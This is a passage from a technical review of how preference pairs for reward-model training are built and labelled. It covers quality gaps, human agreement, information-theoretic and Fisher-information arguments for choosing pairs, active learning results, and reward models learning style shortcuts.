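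The proof covers only the version with a separately drawn rejected answer. It also assumes that the ideal reward stays below a fixed cap on scores. Since the margins keep growing with N, any fixed cap will eventually be too low.

### How many samples to draw

The experiments show more clearly than the bound when to use a small N. Pukdee and colleagues first used a synthetic task with 16 possible answers, a small neural network as the hidden measure of quality, and separately drawn rejected answers. With few training pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 pairs or more, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 per cent.

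This crossover may depend on the test, which gave all pairs of answers equal weight. In a task with 16 equally likely answers, almost a quarter of possible pairs contain two answers from the worse half. At N = 8, the chosen answer comes from that half in only one batch in 256, so the reward model is rarely trained to order poor answers. This gap would matter little to a developer training a strong policy.

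The second experiment used UltraFeedback prompts, answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and a strong existing reward model in place of the hidden measure of quality. A larger N again helped when pairs were scarce, but this time N = 2 matched larger values with enough pairs and never beat them. Accuracy was the same with 8,192 pairs at N = 2 as with 2,048 pairs at N = 16. Rejecting the worst answer worked better than rejecting a random one when there were few pairs, and about equally well when there were many.

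The existing reward model supplied both the training labels and the correct answers for the test, so no label was wrong by the test's standard. This setup isolates the effects of margin and coverage but leaves out the label errors that made N = 2 harmful in the Reddit experiment. With a weak judge, a larger N would probably keep its advantage for longer.

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce. When labels are cheap, they recommend keeping N small and spending the savings on more pairs. In the UltraFeedback example, N = 16 needs a quarter as many pairs but twice as many generated answers (32,768 instead of 16,384).

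Whether this saves any labelling depends on what counts as a label. The paper says that finding the best of N takes about log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Each comparison eliminates one answer, so finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, and finding both the best and the worst takes 22. For 2,048 pairs, that is 45,056 comparisons, more than five times the 8,192 needed at N = 2. A person who can pick out the best of 16 images at a glance doesn't need all these comparisons, but someone reading 16 long answers does. If people have to compare answers two at a time, a large N requires more labelling, and discarding the 21 other comparisons in each tournament would be wasteful.

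### Placing samples between the answers that matter

Raising N widens every margin. The margin between two answers grows faster when a larger share of the policy's answers falls between them in quality, so a developer can also widen particular margins. Pukdee and colleagues call this share the "between mass" and recommend increasing it wherever the reward model will need to tell answers apart.

For safety, the important comparison is between harmful and acceptable answers, so the samples should include plenty of mediocre answers. For reasoning, it is between correct solutions and plausible wrong ones, so the generator should often come close but still make mistakes. For general use, one suggestion is to spread samples over the whole range from middling to good.

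To test this, they made answers in one band of quality more or less common, then drew four samples and paired the best with a random one of the other three. They trained on only 512 pairs per dataset. On safety data, adding low-scoring answers improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. On UltraFeedback, accuracy improved when they made answers in the middle and upper part of the quality range less common, where answers had been concentrated.

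The result on school mathematics is harder to interpret because accuracy improved when answers of middling quality became rarer, although the advice for reasoning seems to call for more of them. The paper attributes this to the generator already being strong. Its typical answers scored about 25, as did the correct answers in the test, while the wrong answers averaged about 15. The gap that mattered was therefore below the middle of the generator's range. This explanation is plausible, but it means a developer has to know where the test pairs lie before deciding which samples to add.

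The same idea could help with a policy's best answers. If a developer discards the worse half of the samples before pairing the best of the rest with a random one of the others, answers that were at the 95th and 99th percentiles move to the 90th and 98th. By the first formula, the margin between them roughly doubles for the same N. The developer has to generate twice as many samples to get the same number of usable ones, and the judge has to be accurate enough to identify the worse half.

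## Do people label wide-gap pairs faster and more reliably?

A deliberate quality gap could improve human labels and reduce the time each one takes. People tend to agree more about wide-gap pairs, but how much more depends heavily on how a study measures the gap. There is very little evidence about whether people label these pairs faster.

### Agreement on narrow and wide gaps

Five sources, including the three below, allow a comparison between wide-gap and narrow-gap pairs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts and judged some of the pairs themselves. Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) groups test comparisons by how much better the annotator had rated the chosen answer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices between recent models' answers three days later, without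 seeing their earlier choices.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) audits 7,165 votes from HelpSteer3, a public dataset with several annotators per pair. *Whose Gold?* groups the MultiPref comparisons by the quality gap between the two models.

| Source | How it measured the gap | What it counted | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Where the summaries came from | Two researchers agree | about 65% | about 80% |
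| *Llama 2* (helpfulness) | The annotator's own rating | A reward model agrees with the annotator | 54.7% | 80.7% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The person's own first rating | The same person chooses the same answer again | 58.6% | 73.9% |
| HelpSteer3 audit | The other annotators' ratings | One more annotator agrees with them | 96.4% | 100% |
| *Whose Gold?* | The gap between the two models | Experts and crowdworkers give the same majority label | 51.9% | 48.6% |

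The summaries give the cleanest comparison because the gap was defined by where each summary came from, before anyone judged them. The hardest pairs contained two samples from the same policy after reinforcement learning, while the easiest contained one sample from a model without that training and one summary written by a person.

Agreement of 65 per cent sounds close to a coin toss, but it understates how often each judge is right. If one summary really is better, and two judges with accuracy a make independent errors, they agree with probability

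a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 65 per cent then corresponds to an accuracy of 77 per cent, and 80 per cent agreement to 89 per cent accuracy. By this estimate, the wider gap removed about half of the errors. The true reduction may be smaller, because summaries written by people also have a recognisable style, and two researchers who both like that style will agree regardless of quality.

In *Llama 2*, the same annotator labeled each pair and rated its gap at the same time, so the label and the rating aren't independent. The figures also measure the accuracy of a reward model, which can fail on close pairs because it misses fine differences or because the labels are noisy. The paper reports that human agreement was higher on distinct pairs but gives no number.

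The three-day test was small and also relied on people's own ratings. People repeated 34 of 46 "much better" choices and 17 of 29 "slightly better" ones, a difference that could easily be chance. More surprisingly, they failed to repeat about a quarter of their "much better" choices.

The HelpSteer3 audit avoids this circularity by predicting each vote from the other annotators' ratings. However, it includes only pairs on which those other annotators agreed about the winner, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) explains that the dataset's developers had already removed pairs with high disagreement. If they removed every pair on which annotators' ratings were far apart, the data could never contain two strong votes for one answer and a third vote for the other. The filter alone could then produce the 100 per cent figure.

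*HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset, collected up to five annotations per sample and kept the three that agreed most. It reports a weighted kappa of 0.706 for helpfulness, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored the discarded annotations and measured 0.389, though the two scores may not cover exactly the same ratings.

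*Whose Gold?* found that a wider gap made no difference to how often people agreed. Some of the disagreement comes from the tie-breaking rule, since each group had only two members per comparison. The gap is also between the two models, not between the two answers in a pair. Still, the result suggests that pairing a strong model with a weak one may not make people more likely to agree about the answers.

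### Near-ties, missing skill and different tastes

People disagree about a pair because the answers are nearly equal, because someone lacks the skill to tell them apart, or because people want different things. A wider gap removes near-ties almost by definition. Much of the disagreement in the summary data seems to have been random error of this kind. Two labellers agreed 72 per cent of the time, and taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, close to the 78 or so expected if errors were independent.

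A wider gap makes up for an annotator's lack of skill only if the annotator can see the gap. Changing Thursday to Saturday ruins the boiler note, and anyone who checks the date will notice. A wrong filing deadline in a legal memo is just as serious, but a layperson would probably judge the memo by its prose. Annotators also need to read carefully. When Stiennon and colleagues discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95 per cent, presumably because one had noticed something the other had missed, though some of the increase may have come from one person deferring to the other.

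Hiring experts doesn't guarantee reliable labels. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on realistic professional tasks, experts from the relevant occupation agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. In *sudo L7* (2026), a study of coding agents, a second engineer chose the same attempt as the first in 14 of 15 pairs. With so few pairs, the true agreement rate could be below 70 per cent.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well expert labels matched a deliberate quality gap. They used different prompts to make Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 legal tasks at three quality levels. Practising lawyers then made 1,530 comparisons, and their choices matched the intended order only 66.9 per cent of the time.

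Pooling the roughly 51 comparisons for each task brought the lawyers' order much closer to the intended one, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 (1 would be a perfect match). The gap was therefore real on most tasks, but one lawyer's label was weak evidence of it. Labels based on the prompts would have been more accurate than a single lawyer's opinion on each pair.

Different tastes are the hardest cause of disagreement to remove. Zhang and colleagues studied pairs on which annotators chose different winners and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. Such pairs made up 39 per cent of MultiPref and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2. The team sorted samples from both datasets by hand, allowing several causes per pair. Differences over length contributed to 38 per cent of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent in the HelpSteer2 sample. Ambiguous prompts contributed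 to 20 and 22 per cent, and factual errors and other outright failures to 14 and 24 per cent.

In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, so each side saw a wide gap. Where they disagree about length, making the long answer longer and the short one shorter would strengthen both preferences. A developer can get people with different tastes to agree by making one answer bad in a way everyone dislikes, such as leaving the date out of the boiler note, but the label then contains no information about the question that divided them.

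### Do people decide faster?

Psychologists have good evidence that people make easy choices faster. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites experiments in which people decided faster when their preferences were stronger. It also cites the drift-diffusion model of these decisions, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. A wider gap between the options makes the evidence drift faster towards the better one, which makes decisions faster and more accurate.

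In the simplest version, with the same threshold for both options, a person who picks the better option with probability p needs this fraction of the time that a tie would take:

2(2p − 1) / ln[ p / (1 − p) ]

In the model, deciding takes 0.91 times as long as it does for equally good answers when the gap is wide enough for 75 per cent accuracy, and 0.61 times as long at 95 per cent. The gap therefore has to be very wide to save much time, and it shortens only the deciding. Suppose a judge spends a minute reading two boiler notes and, if they are equally good, another minute choosing. Widening the gap until the judge is right 95 per cent of the time would cut the total from 120 seconds to about 97. The saving could be larger if the judge stops reading as soon as one answer is obviously bad, which the model doesn't cover.

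In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in real preference data by training reward models on MultiPref. They used annotators' response times as a sign of how strong each preference was, comparing times only within the same annotator. The models did poorly. They suggest that the times were misleading because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and give reasons for it. Agreement among the four annotators was a much better signal, and using it improved the score on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 3.0 points.

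Research on school assessment comes closer to the question, but it measures how hard a comparison feels, not how long it takes. In *The Complexity of Assessing Student Work Using Comparative Judgment* (2017), 49 judges made about 2,000 comparisons of student essays. Judges found comparisons easier as the gap in quality widened, but only when they chose the essay that the group as a whole ranked higher. When they chose the other essay, they found the comparison hard whatever the gap.

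Nobody seems to have published a study that times the same people on wide-gap and narrow-gap pairs of long model answers of similar length. In *GDPval*, each comparison took over an hour on average. If labelers spend most of that time reading the files, a wider gap won't make them much faster.

### Should developers discard uncertain labels?

A developer can also collect ordinary pairs, without constructing a gap, and keep only the confident labels. Stiennon and colleagues tried this. Their labellers rated their confidence on a nine-point scale, and the team found the level above which each labeller agreed with the researchers 80 per cent of the time. Labels below that level were less useful, but leaving them out made the reward model worse. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

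Filtering leaves less data, so that result doesn't show which pairs are worth paying for. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept the amount of data fixed. They trained a reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 pairs from the same summary data: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture that followed the original distribution of agreement, and a random sample. They then tested each model on 1,267 other comparisons. The mixture gave the highest accuracy, and the low-agreement pairs were clearly the worst.

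The choice of training pairs also affected what the reward models learned. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' rewards with expert ratings of news summaries. For the model trained on high-agreement pairs, the rank correlation was 0.75 with factual consistency but only 0.35 with coherence. For the model trained on the mixture, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.54. People presumably find it easier to agree that a summary is wrong than that it reads badly. If so, keeping only high-agreement pairs changes both how noisy the labels are and what the reward model learns.

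Some developers still discard uncertain labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the 291 clear preferences out of 673 because the "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent. It gives no comparison with a model trained on all 673.

### Picking the best and worst of four

Best-worst scaling lets people skip the hardest comparison without discarding any labels. A person sees four items and picks the best and the worst. If A is the best and D is the worst, then, as *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) spells out, five of the six pairs have an answer:

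- A beats B, C and D.
- B and C each beat D.

Only the order of B and C remains unknown. If quality follows a normal distribution, B and C are the closest pair on average, 0.59 standard deviations apart, so the person avoids the comparison most likely to be a near-tie. For n items, the two choices determine the order of 2n − 3 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. This share falls as the group grows, to 13 of 28 pairs for eight items.

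West-of-N would keep only A over D. The other four pairs take no extra work, and one of them compares the best answer with the second best, the kind of comparison a strong policy needs.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared the two methods on 3,207 English words and short phrases. One group of crowdworkers rated how positive each term was on a nine-point scale. Another saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's score from this second group was the share of times people picked it as most positive minus the share for most negative. The researchers then split the annotations in half at random, ranked the terms from each half, and measured how well the two rankings matched.

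With about 32,000 annotations in each half, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. The difference was much larger for awkward phrases, such as positive phrases containing a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. Workers who rated the same term twice changed their rating 37 per cent of the time.

Best-worst scaling needed 30 per cent as many annotations as the rating scale to reach a reliability of 0.95. But each annotation covers four terms, so workers read about 12 terms for every term in the list, compared with 10 for the rating scale. The extra reading hardly matters for single words, but it could cancel the advantage for long answers, where reading takes most of the time. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure mental effort, and comparing four long answers at once may be harder than comparing two.

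### Costs that move elsewhere

Deliberately building a quality gap into pairs replaces some of the work of labelling with the work of producing the gap. The programmers who inserted bugs for CriticGPT had to understand the code well enough to break it subtly, which may take longer than comparing two programs. Prompting a model for a bad answer takes far less work, but somebody has to write and test the prompts. For *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer with more than 30 years of experience reviewed several ways of creating the quality levels before the team settled on one.

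Someone also has to check that the gap is real. If a developer expects about 80 per cent of the constructed labels to be right and wants to measure the figure to within 3 percentage points, a random sample of about 680 pairs is enough, however large the dataset. At two minutes per pair, checking the sample takes 23 hours, while labelling all 271,000 prompts in the Tülu 3 experiment would take about 9,000 hours.

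The checkers make mistakes too. If the constructed labels have accuracy a and the checkers have accuracy c, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)

With a at 80 per cent and c at 90, the observed agreement is 74 per cent, so the developer would underestimate the labels' accuracy without a correction. The sample also shows how many labels are wrong but not which ones. For tasks like those in *GDPval*, where one comparison takes more than an hour, even this check would take over 680 hours of expert time.

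## How much does an easy comparison teach?

A reliable label is useful only if it improves the reward model. A pair that is easy for the judge gets a reliable label because the judge can answer with confidence. But the pair may also be easy for the reward model, and if the model can already predict the answer, it learns nothing from the label.

The judge can easily mark down both the vague boiler note and the one that says Saturday instead of Thursday. The reward model can also easily mark down the vague note. But if it has not learned to check dates, it would score the Saturday note about the same as the correct one, so it has a lot to learn from that label.

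### The learner's uncertainty minus the judge's

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies robots that learn what a person wants by showing two possible movements and asking which is better. In its example, a household robot has to learn how fast to move when it reaches for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the ideal. People can't see the difference between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, so their answers to that comparison are close to random, even though a correct answer would rule out half the range.

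Bıyık and colleagues therefore choose questions by their information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the judge's true preferences)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the judge will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the judge's preferences exactly, which is the judge's own indecision. With two identical notes, both terms are one bit, so the gain is zero. When everyone is known to reject one of the notes, both terms are close to zero, and so is the gain. The gain is largest when the learner can't guess the answer and the judge has no doubt about it.

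The answer to a comparison can be hard to predict even when the gap is wide. Suppose the person's score for a speed falls by one point for every metre per second away from the ideal. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second then gives about 0.007 bits of information. A choice between 2 and 8 splits the range at the same point, 5 metres per second, but gives about 0.76 bits, roughly a hundred times as much.

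Many earlier systems used a criterion called volume removal, which favours questions whose answers should eliminate the most hypotheses about the person's preferences. Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical options maximise it. If a person with given preferences picks the first option with probability p, the expected volume removed is

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

A question's score can't exceed ½, and it reaches ½ only at p = ½. Two copies of the same movement give p = ½ whatever the person's preferences are, so this useless question gets the highest possible score. The paper argues that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for a good question usually got stuck before finding it.

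Developers can make a similar mistake with language models by sending a judge every pair in which the reward model gives each answer a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The model may predict this because it has not yet learned what matters, or because it has and the answers are equally good. Only the first kind of pair is useful to judge.

In simulations of four robot tasks, each with 100 simulated people, the robot learned faster from questions chosen by information gain than from questions chosen by volume removal. The information-gain questions also led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Fifteen people then tried two of the simulated tasks, and twelve tried a real robot. Each answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot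 had learned from those questions. These were small studies with simple rewards, and the method needs a good model of when the judge will hesitate, which is harder to build for long answers than for robot movements.

The method can also subtract a penalty from each question's value, such as a penalty for the time it takes to answer. Bıyık and colleagues proved that the learner should stop asking once every remaining question is worth less than its penalty.

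### Counting the bits in a label

A comparison's label carries at most one bit of information. Bıyık's later dissertation, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), calls this an important limitation of comparisons, because a demonstration reveals a person's choice at every step.

Suppose the learner has no idea which of two answers is better, and the judge is right with probability a. The label then carries 1 − H(a) bits about which answer is better, where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). If the learner already has an opinion, the label carries less:

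| Learner's confidence before the label | Judge right 65% of the time | Judge right 90% of the time | Judge always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.066 bits | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.024 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.003 bits | 0.025 bits | 0.08 bits |

The top row supports using a deliberate gap, because raising the judge's accuracy from 65 to 90 per cent makes each label carry eight times as much information. The difference is usually smaller in real data. The researchers who compared Reddit summaries were right an estimated 77 per cent of the time on the hardest pairs and 89 per cent on the easiest, or 0.22 and 0.50 bits per label. The same calculation works for labels assigned by construction if somebody has measured their accuracy. Labels based on model size are about 80 per cent accurate, so each carries 0.28 bits if the learner knows nothing beforehand.

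In the bottom row, where the learner is already 99 per cent sure, even a perfect judge adds only 0.08 bits. A judge with 90 per cent accuracy adds less there than a judge with 65 per cent accuracy adds on a pair the learner can't predict. The two judges add the same amount when the learner is about 97 per cent sure of the easier pair, so a developer who widens the gap past that point would do better with the noisier labels on the harder pairs.

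These figures assume that the reward model's confidence is justified. A model that assigns 99 per cent probability to the wrong preference learns a great deal from the label, but the developer can't find such pairs by looking for those where the model's confidence is low.

### What one pair teaches about other pairs

The bits so far measure only the information a label gives about one pair, but a reward model has to generalize to answers nobody has compared. Statisticians measure a label's contribution to this with Fisher information, which determines how precisely a set of labels can estimate a parameter. If n labels each carry information I, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(nI).

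In the simplest reward model, a note's score is a weight w times a single feature, such as how specific the note is. If the true weight is 1 and two notes differ by t on this feature, the better note wins with probability p = σ(t), and a label's information about w is t²p(1 − p).

| Difference in the feature, t | Better answer wins | Information about this pair's score difference, p(1 − p) | Information about the shared weight, t²p(1 − p) |
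|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 |

An evenly matched pair is still the most informative for estimating that pair's score difference, but the best pair for estimating the weight that all answers share is one where the better answer wins about 92 per cent of the time (t = 2.4). Estimating the weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 230 labels at t = 2.4, compared with about 1,700 at t = 0.5 and 1,100 at t = 6.

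The two columns differ because the same error in the estimated score difference causes a smaller error in the weight when the difference is larger. Similarly, measuring a stack of 100 sheets of paper and dividing by 100 gives the thickness of one sheet, with the measuring error also divided by 100. Here, the error is divided by t, which is where the factor t² comes from. But the score difference becomes harder to estimate as t grows, because the better answer almost always wins and a win no longer shows how much better it is. Past t = 2.4, this loss of precision outweighs the benefit of dividing by a larger t.

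A reward model uses the same weights to score every answer, which is a reason to prefer a wider quality gap than would be best if each answer had its own separate score, as players do in a chess ranking. With separate scores, a developer would learn most about the difference between two answers when they were closely matched. The 92 per cent figure is also higher than the estimated accuracy on even the easiest summary comparisons, so ordinary pairs may often be closer in quality than is ideal.

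The ideal gap depends on the weight the developer is trying to learn. If the true weight were 2, the best difference in the feature would be 1.2. Statisticians call such a choice of comparisons locally optimal, as *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) explains. In practice, developers start from a rough estimate and revise it as labels come in.

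With several features, the information becomes a matrix. Each pair contributes p(1 − p) times the products of its feature differences. A common rule called D-optimality picks the set of pairs that maximizes the matrix's determinant, which depends on the variety of the pairs as well as the size of their gaps. Ten pairs that differ only in whether the date is right give a determinant of zero, because they provide no information about the weight on tone. Five pairs about dates and five about tone, all at t = 2.4, give 2.2 × 2.2, or about 4.8.

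Some close pairs can also be very informative when the answers differ in several features. Suppose one note has the right date but is blunt, the other is friendly but vague, and each advantage is worth 3 points. The notes tie despite these large differences, and the label's information about the difference between the two weights is 3² × 0.25 = 2.25. A pair that differs in only one feature gives at most 0.44 about that feature's weight. Making one answer worse in every respect rules out this trade-off, so a reward model seldom learns from constructed pairs how much friendliness makes up for a missing date.

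### Why labels by construction don't fit the formula

The Fisher calculation assumes that somebody picks a pair and the judge then makes a partly random choice, preferring the better answer with probability p. At the ideal gap, the worse answer wins 8 per cent of the time. The learner needs these upsets to estimate the weight, because more upsets mean a smaller weight.

When a developer makes a pair by damaging a good answer, the damaged version always loses. This is true whether the flaw is a wrong date or one clumsy phrase, so the labels don't show which flaw is worse. As with pairs made from the best and worst answers in a batch, larger score differences always fit the labels better. Labels from contrasting prompts are sometimes wrong, but the error rate depends on how well the instruction worked, so it doesn't measure the quality gap the way a judge's split votes do.

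If two independent sources write the chosen and rejected answers, the Bradley–Terry formula holds only for Pukdee and colleagues' log-ratio score, so the Fisher information measures how much a pair teaches about what distinguishes the sources. In the school mathematics data, formatting alone separated two models perfectly, so a learner that had picked up the formatting could predict every label, and further pairs would have taught it almost nothing about mathematics. A developer therefore can't expect to get the most informative gap by aiming for 92 per cent label accuracy in constructed pairs.

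### Moderate gaps and varied pairs

Active learning means choosing which pairs to label based on what the learner already knows. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents Fisher information as a sound basis for this choice.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied the matrix formula to the features in a reward model's last layer. They compared eight ways of choosing pairs of answers from three language models, with an existing reward model standing in for human judges. They measured how well the new reward model ranked 500 answers to each prompt and how good its top choice was. D-optimality gave better and more stable results than choosing the pairs with either the smallest or the widest predicted gaps. The paper recommends moderate gaps between varied answers, and likens the widest gaps to a chess match between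 a world champion and a beginner.

All the methods generally improved when they could also compare answers to different prompts, and the near-tie rule improved the most. One likely reason is that equally scored answers to the same prompt often have nearly identical text, so there is little difference to learn from.

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) derives the same two requirements for DPO. A pair is most informative when its two answers are similar in quality, so that the label is uncertain, but would change the model in very different ways. The method draws half of the pairs from the current policy as usual. For each of the other pairs, it samples one answer from a version of the policy pushed slightly further from the reference model and one from a version pulled slightly back towards it. This creates a mild gap in the direction training is already moving.

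The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, with a reward model as the judge. After a second round of training, the model trained with this method had an average reward of −9.80, against −10.16 for ordinary pairs and −10.13 for pairing the best of eight answers with the worst. It had also drifted less from the reference model than either, and it reached the other methods' final reward with about 40 per cent less training. The comparison with best-of-eight doesn't isolate the effect of gap size, because the best and worst answers were chosen by the policy's own DPO score, which may have ranked them poorly. The judge was also built to follow the Bradley–Terry model, so its errors on close pairs were the kind the theory assumes.

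### When near-ties are worth labelling

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimality and similar rules aim at the wrong goal. These rules try to estimate the weights precisely, but a reward model mainly has to put each pair in the right order. If an estimated score difference is 3 with a margin of error of 2, the order is already settled. If it is 0.1 with a margin of 0.5, it isn't. They therefore choose the pair with the largest value of

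margin of error − size of the estimated difference

In one of their examples, d pairs share no features. All but one have a true score difference of 1, and the last has a small difference ε. A rule that only reduces uncertainty spreads its labels over all the pairs and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The new rule drops each pair once its order is clear and needs about d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and the new rule needs 200.

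The experiments used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and trained only the final layer of a small reward model. D-optimality did well at first and then levelled off. Choosing the pairs predicted to be closest to a tie was slow at first but eventually nearly matched the new rule, which did best overall. This suggests labelling clear and varied pairs first, then moving to close ones once the reward model has learned the basics.

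The argument depends on treating every pair's order as equally important. In the example, half of the 200 labels go to one pair whose answers are almost equally good, so ranking them wrongly would do little harm. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model has to represent fine differences, not just pick a winner. That is a good reason to care about close pairs of strong answers, but a weaker reason to care about close pairs of poor ones.

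Near-ties also become less useful as the judge gets noisier. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) simulated judges ranking items such as student essays. With low to moderate noise, choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes gave the most accurate rankings. At the highest noise levels, choosing pairs to spread the estimated scores apart did better.

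### When wide gaps win

The strongest evidence for wide gaps comes from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, they collected answers from 30 models and predicted each answer's score and how uncertain that prediction was. They then chose a pair for a language model to judge. They trained reward models on the resulting datasets and tested them on RewardBench 2. They also used the datasets to train policies with DPO, which they tested on four other benchmarks. The table gives the gains over the starting model in percentage points. The researchers treat differences of less than 2 points on RewardBench 2, or 0.8 points after DPO, as noise.

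| How they chose the pair | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Average gain after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be the best | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| Largest gap that the predictions allow | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| Best and worst of all 30, after judging every answer | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B, with no judge | 10.0 | 13.7 |

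The rule that produced the best reward model adds the uncertainty of both predictions to the predicted gap. It therefore favours pairs that the judge will probably find easy but whose outcome the learner may not yet know. Zhao and Jun also reward uncertainty, but they subtract the gap instead of adding it.

Melikidze and colleagues attribute the result to cleaner labels on wide-gap pairs. Their judge rated each answer separately on a five-point scale, so its choice between two strong answers may have depended on quirks in the ratings, which Fisher information doesn't account for. The 30 models also provided varied pairs at every gap size. When the same two Qwen models supplied every pair, the policy improved the most, but the reward model did far worse than with random pairs. The researchers attribute the reward model's poor result to the lack of variety, which fits the determinant rule because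 many pairs that differ in the same way leave most of the weights undetermined.

Active selection may offer little when all the answers come from one policy. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO on fresh samples. They selected the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the widest gap in the policy's own implicit reward. This did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some training runs of the weakest model from collapsing.

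Oh and colleagues suggest that random samples from a modern policy are already informative enough. Their rule may also have been poor, because it picked the pairs with the widest gap by the policy's own score, and the policy can already predict the labels of those pairs.

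## Can the model learn the wrong difference between the two answers?

A reward model can predict every label in a dataset without learning what makes an answer good. Training favours any feature that separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, whether that feature is quality or a shortcut that merely accompanies quality in the data. For example, if 80 per cent of the chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones, a model can reach 80 per cent accuracy by counting tokens (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *RRM*).

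Taking the two answers from sources of unequal quality nearly always gives the model a shortcut, as formatting did in Curci and colleagues' pairs. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise which model had written a text, with high accuracy across many combinations of models. For chat models, even the first few tokens helped identify the source.

### Right for the wrong reason

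Suppose the reward for a note is w_q times its quality plus w_s times its style, and both weights start at zero. In every training pair, the chosen note is 1 unit better in quality and 3 units better in style. Each update under the Bradley–Terry loss adds a multiple of these differences to the weights, so after any amount of training

(w_q, w_s) = c × (1, 3)

for some positive c. The chosen note leads by c(1 × 1 + 3 × 3) = 10c. The model labels every training pair correctly, but nine tenths of the lead comes from style.

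Suppose a new note is 1 unit better in quality than its rival but 0.5 units worse in style. Its lead is c(1 − 3 × 0.5) = −0.5c, so the model ranks it as the loser. Training on more pairs of the original kind only increases c, which makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. The model would score 100 per cent on a test set built in the same way as the training pairs, so the test would miss the error. Liu, Xiong and colleagues prove more generally that when quality and a shortcut are perfectly correlated, training can't establish which of them the labels depend on.

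A few exceptions help a great deal. If the better note has the worse style in one pair in ten, again by 3 units, the style weight eventually settles at about 0.37 while the quality weight keeps growing. The loss is largest on the pairs the model gets wrong, so the exceptions have a disproportionate influence. With enough training, the model then ranks the new note correctly.

### Evidence from trained reward models

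In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on right and wrong answers, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The top-scoring model picked the right answer 74.7 per cent of the time when the styles matched, 89.0 per cent when the right answer had the more elaborate style, and 46.6 per cent when the wrong answer did. Another model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a copy with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

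In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and had three people judge each pair of versions. Four reward models trained on the same public data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness. Yet their training data favoured jargon only slightly. When just one answer in a training pair used it, that answer was chosen 54.4 per cent of the time. The reward models seem to have amplified this weak pattern, although they may also have inherited a bias towards jargon from the language models they were built on.

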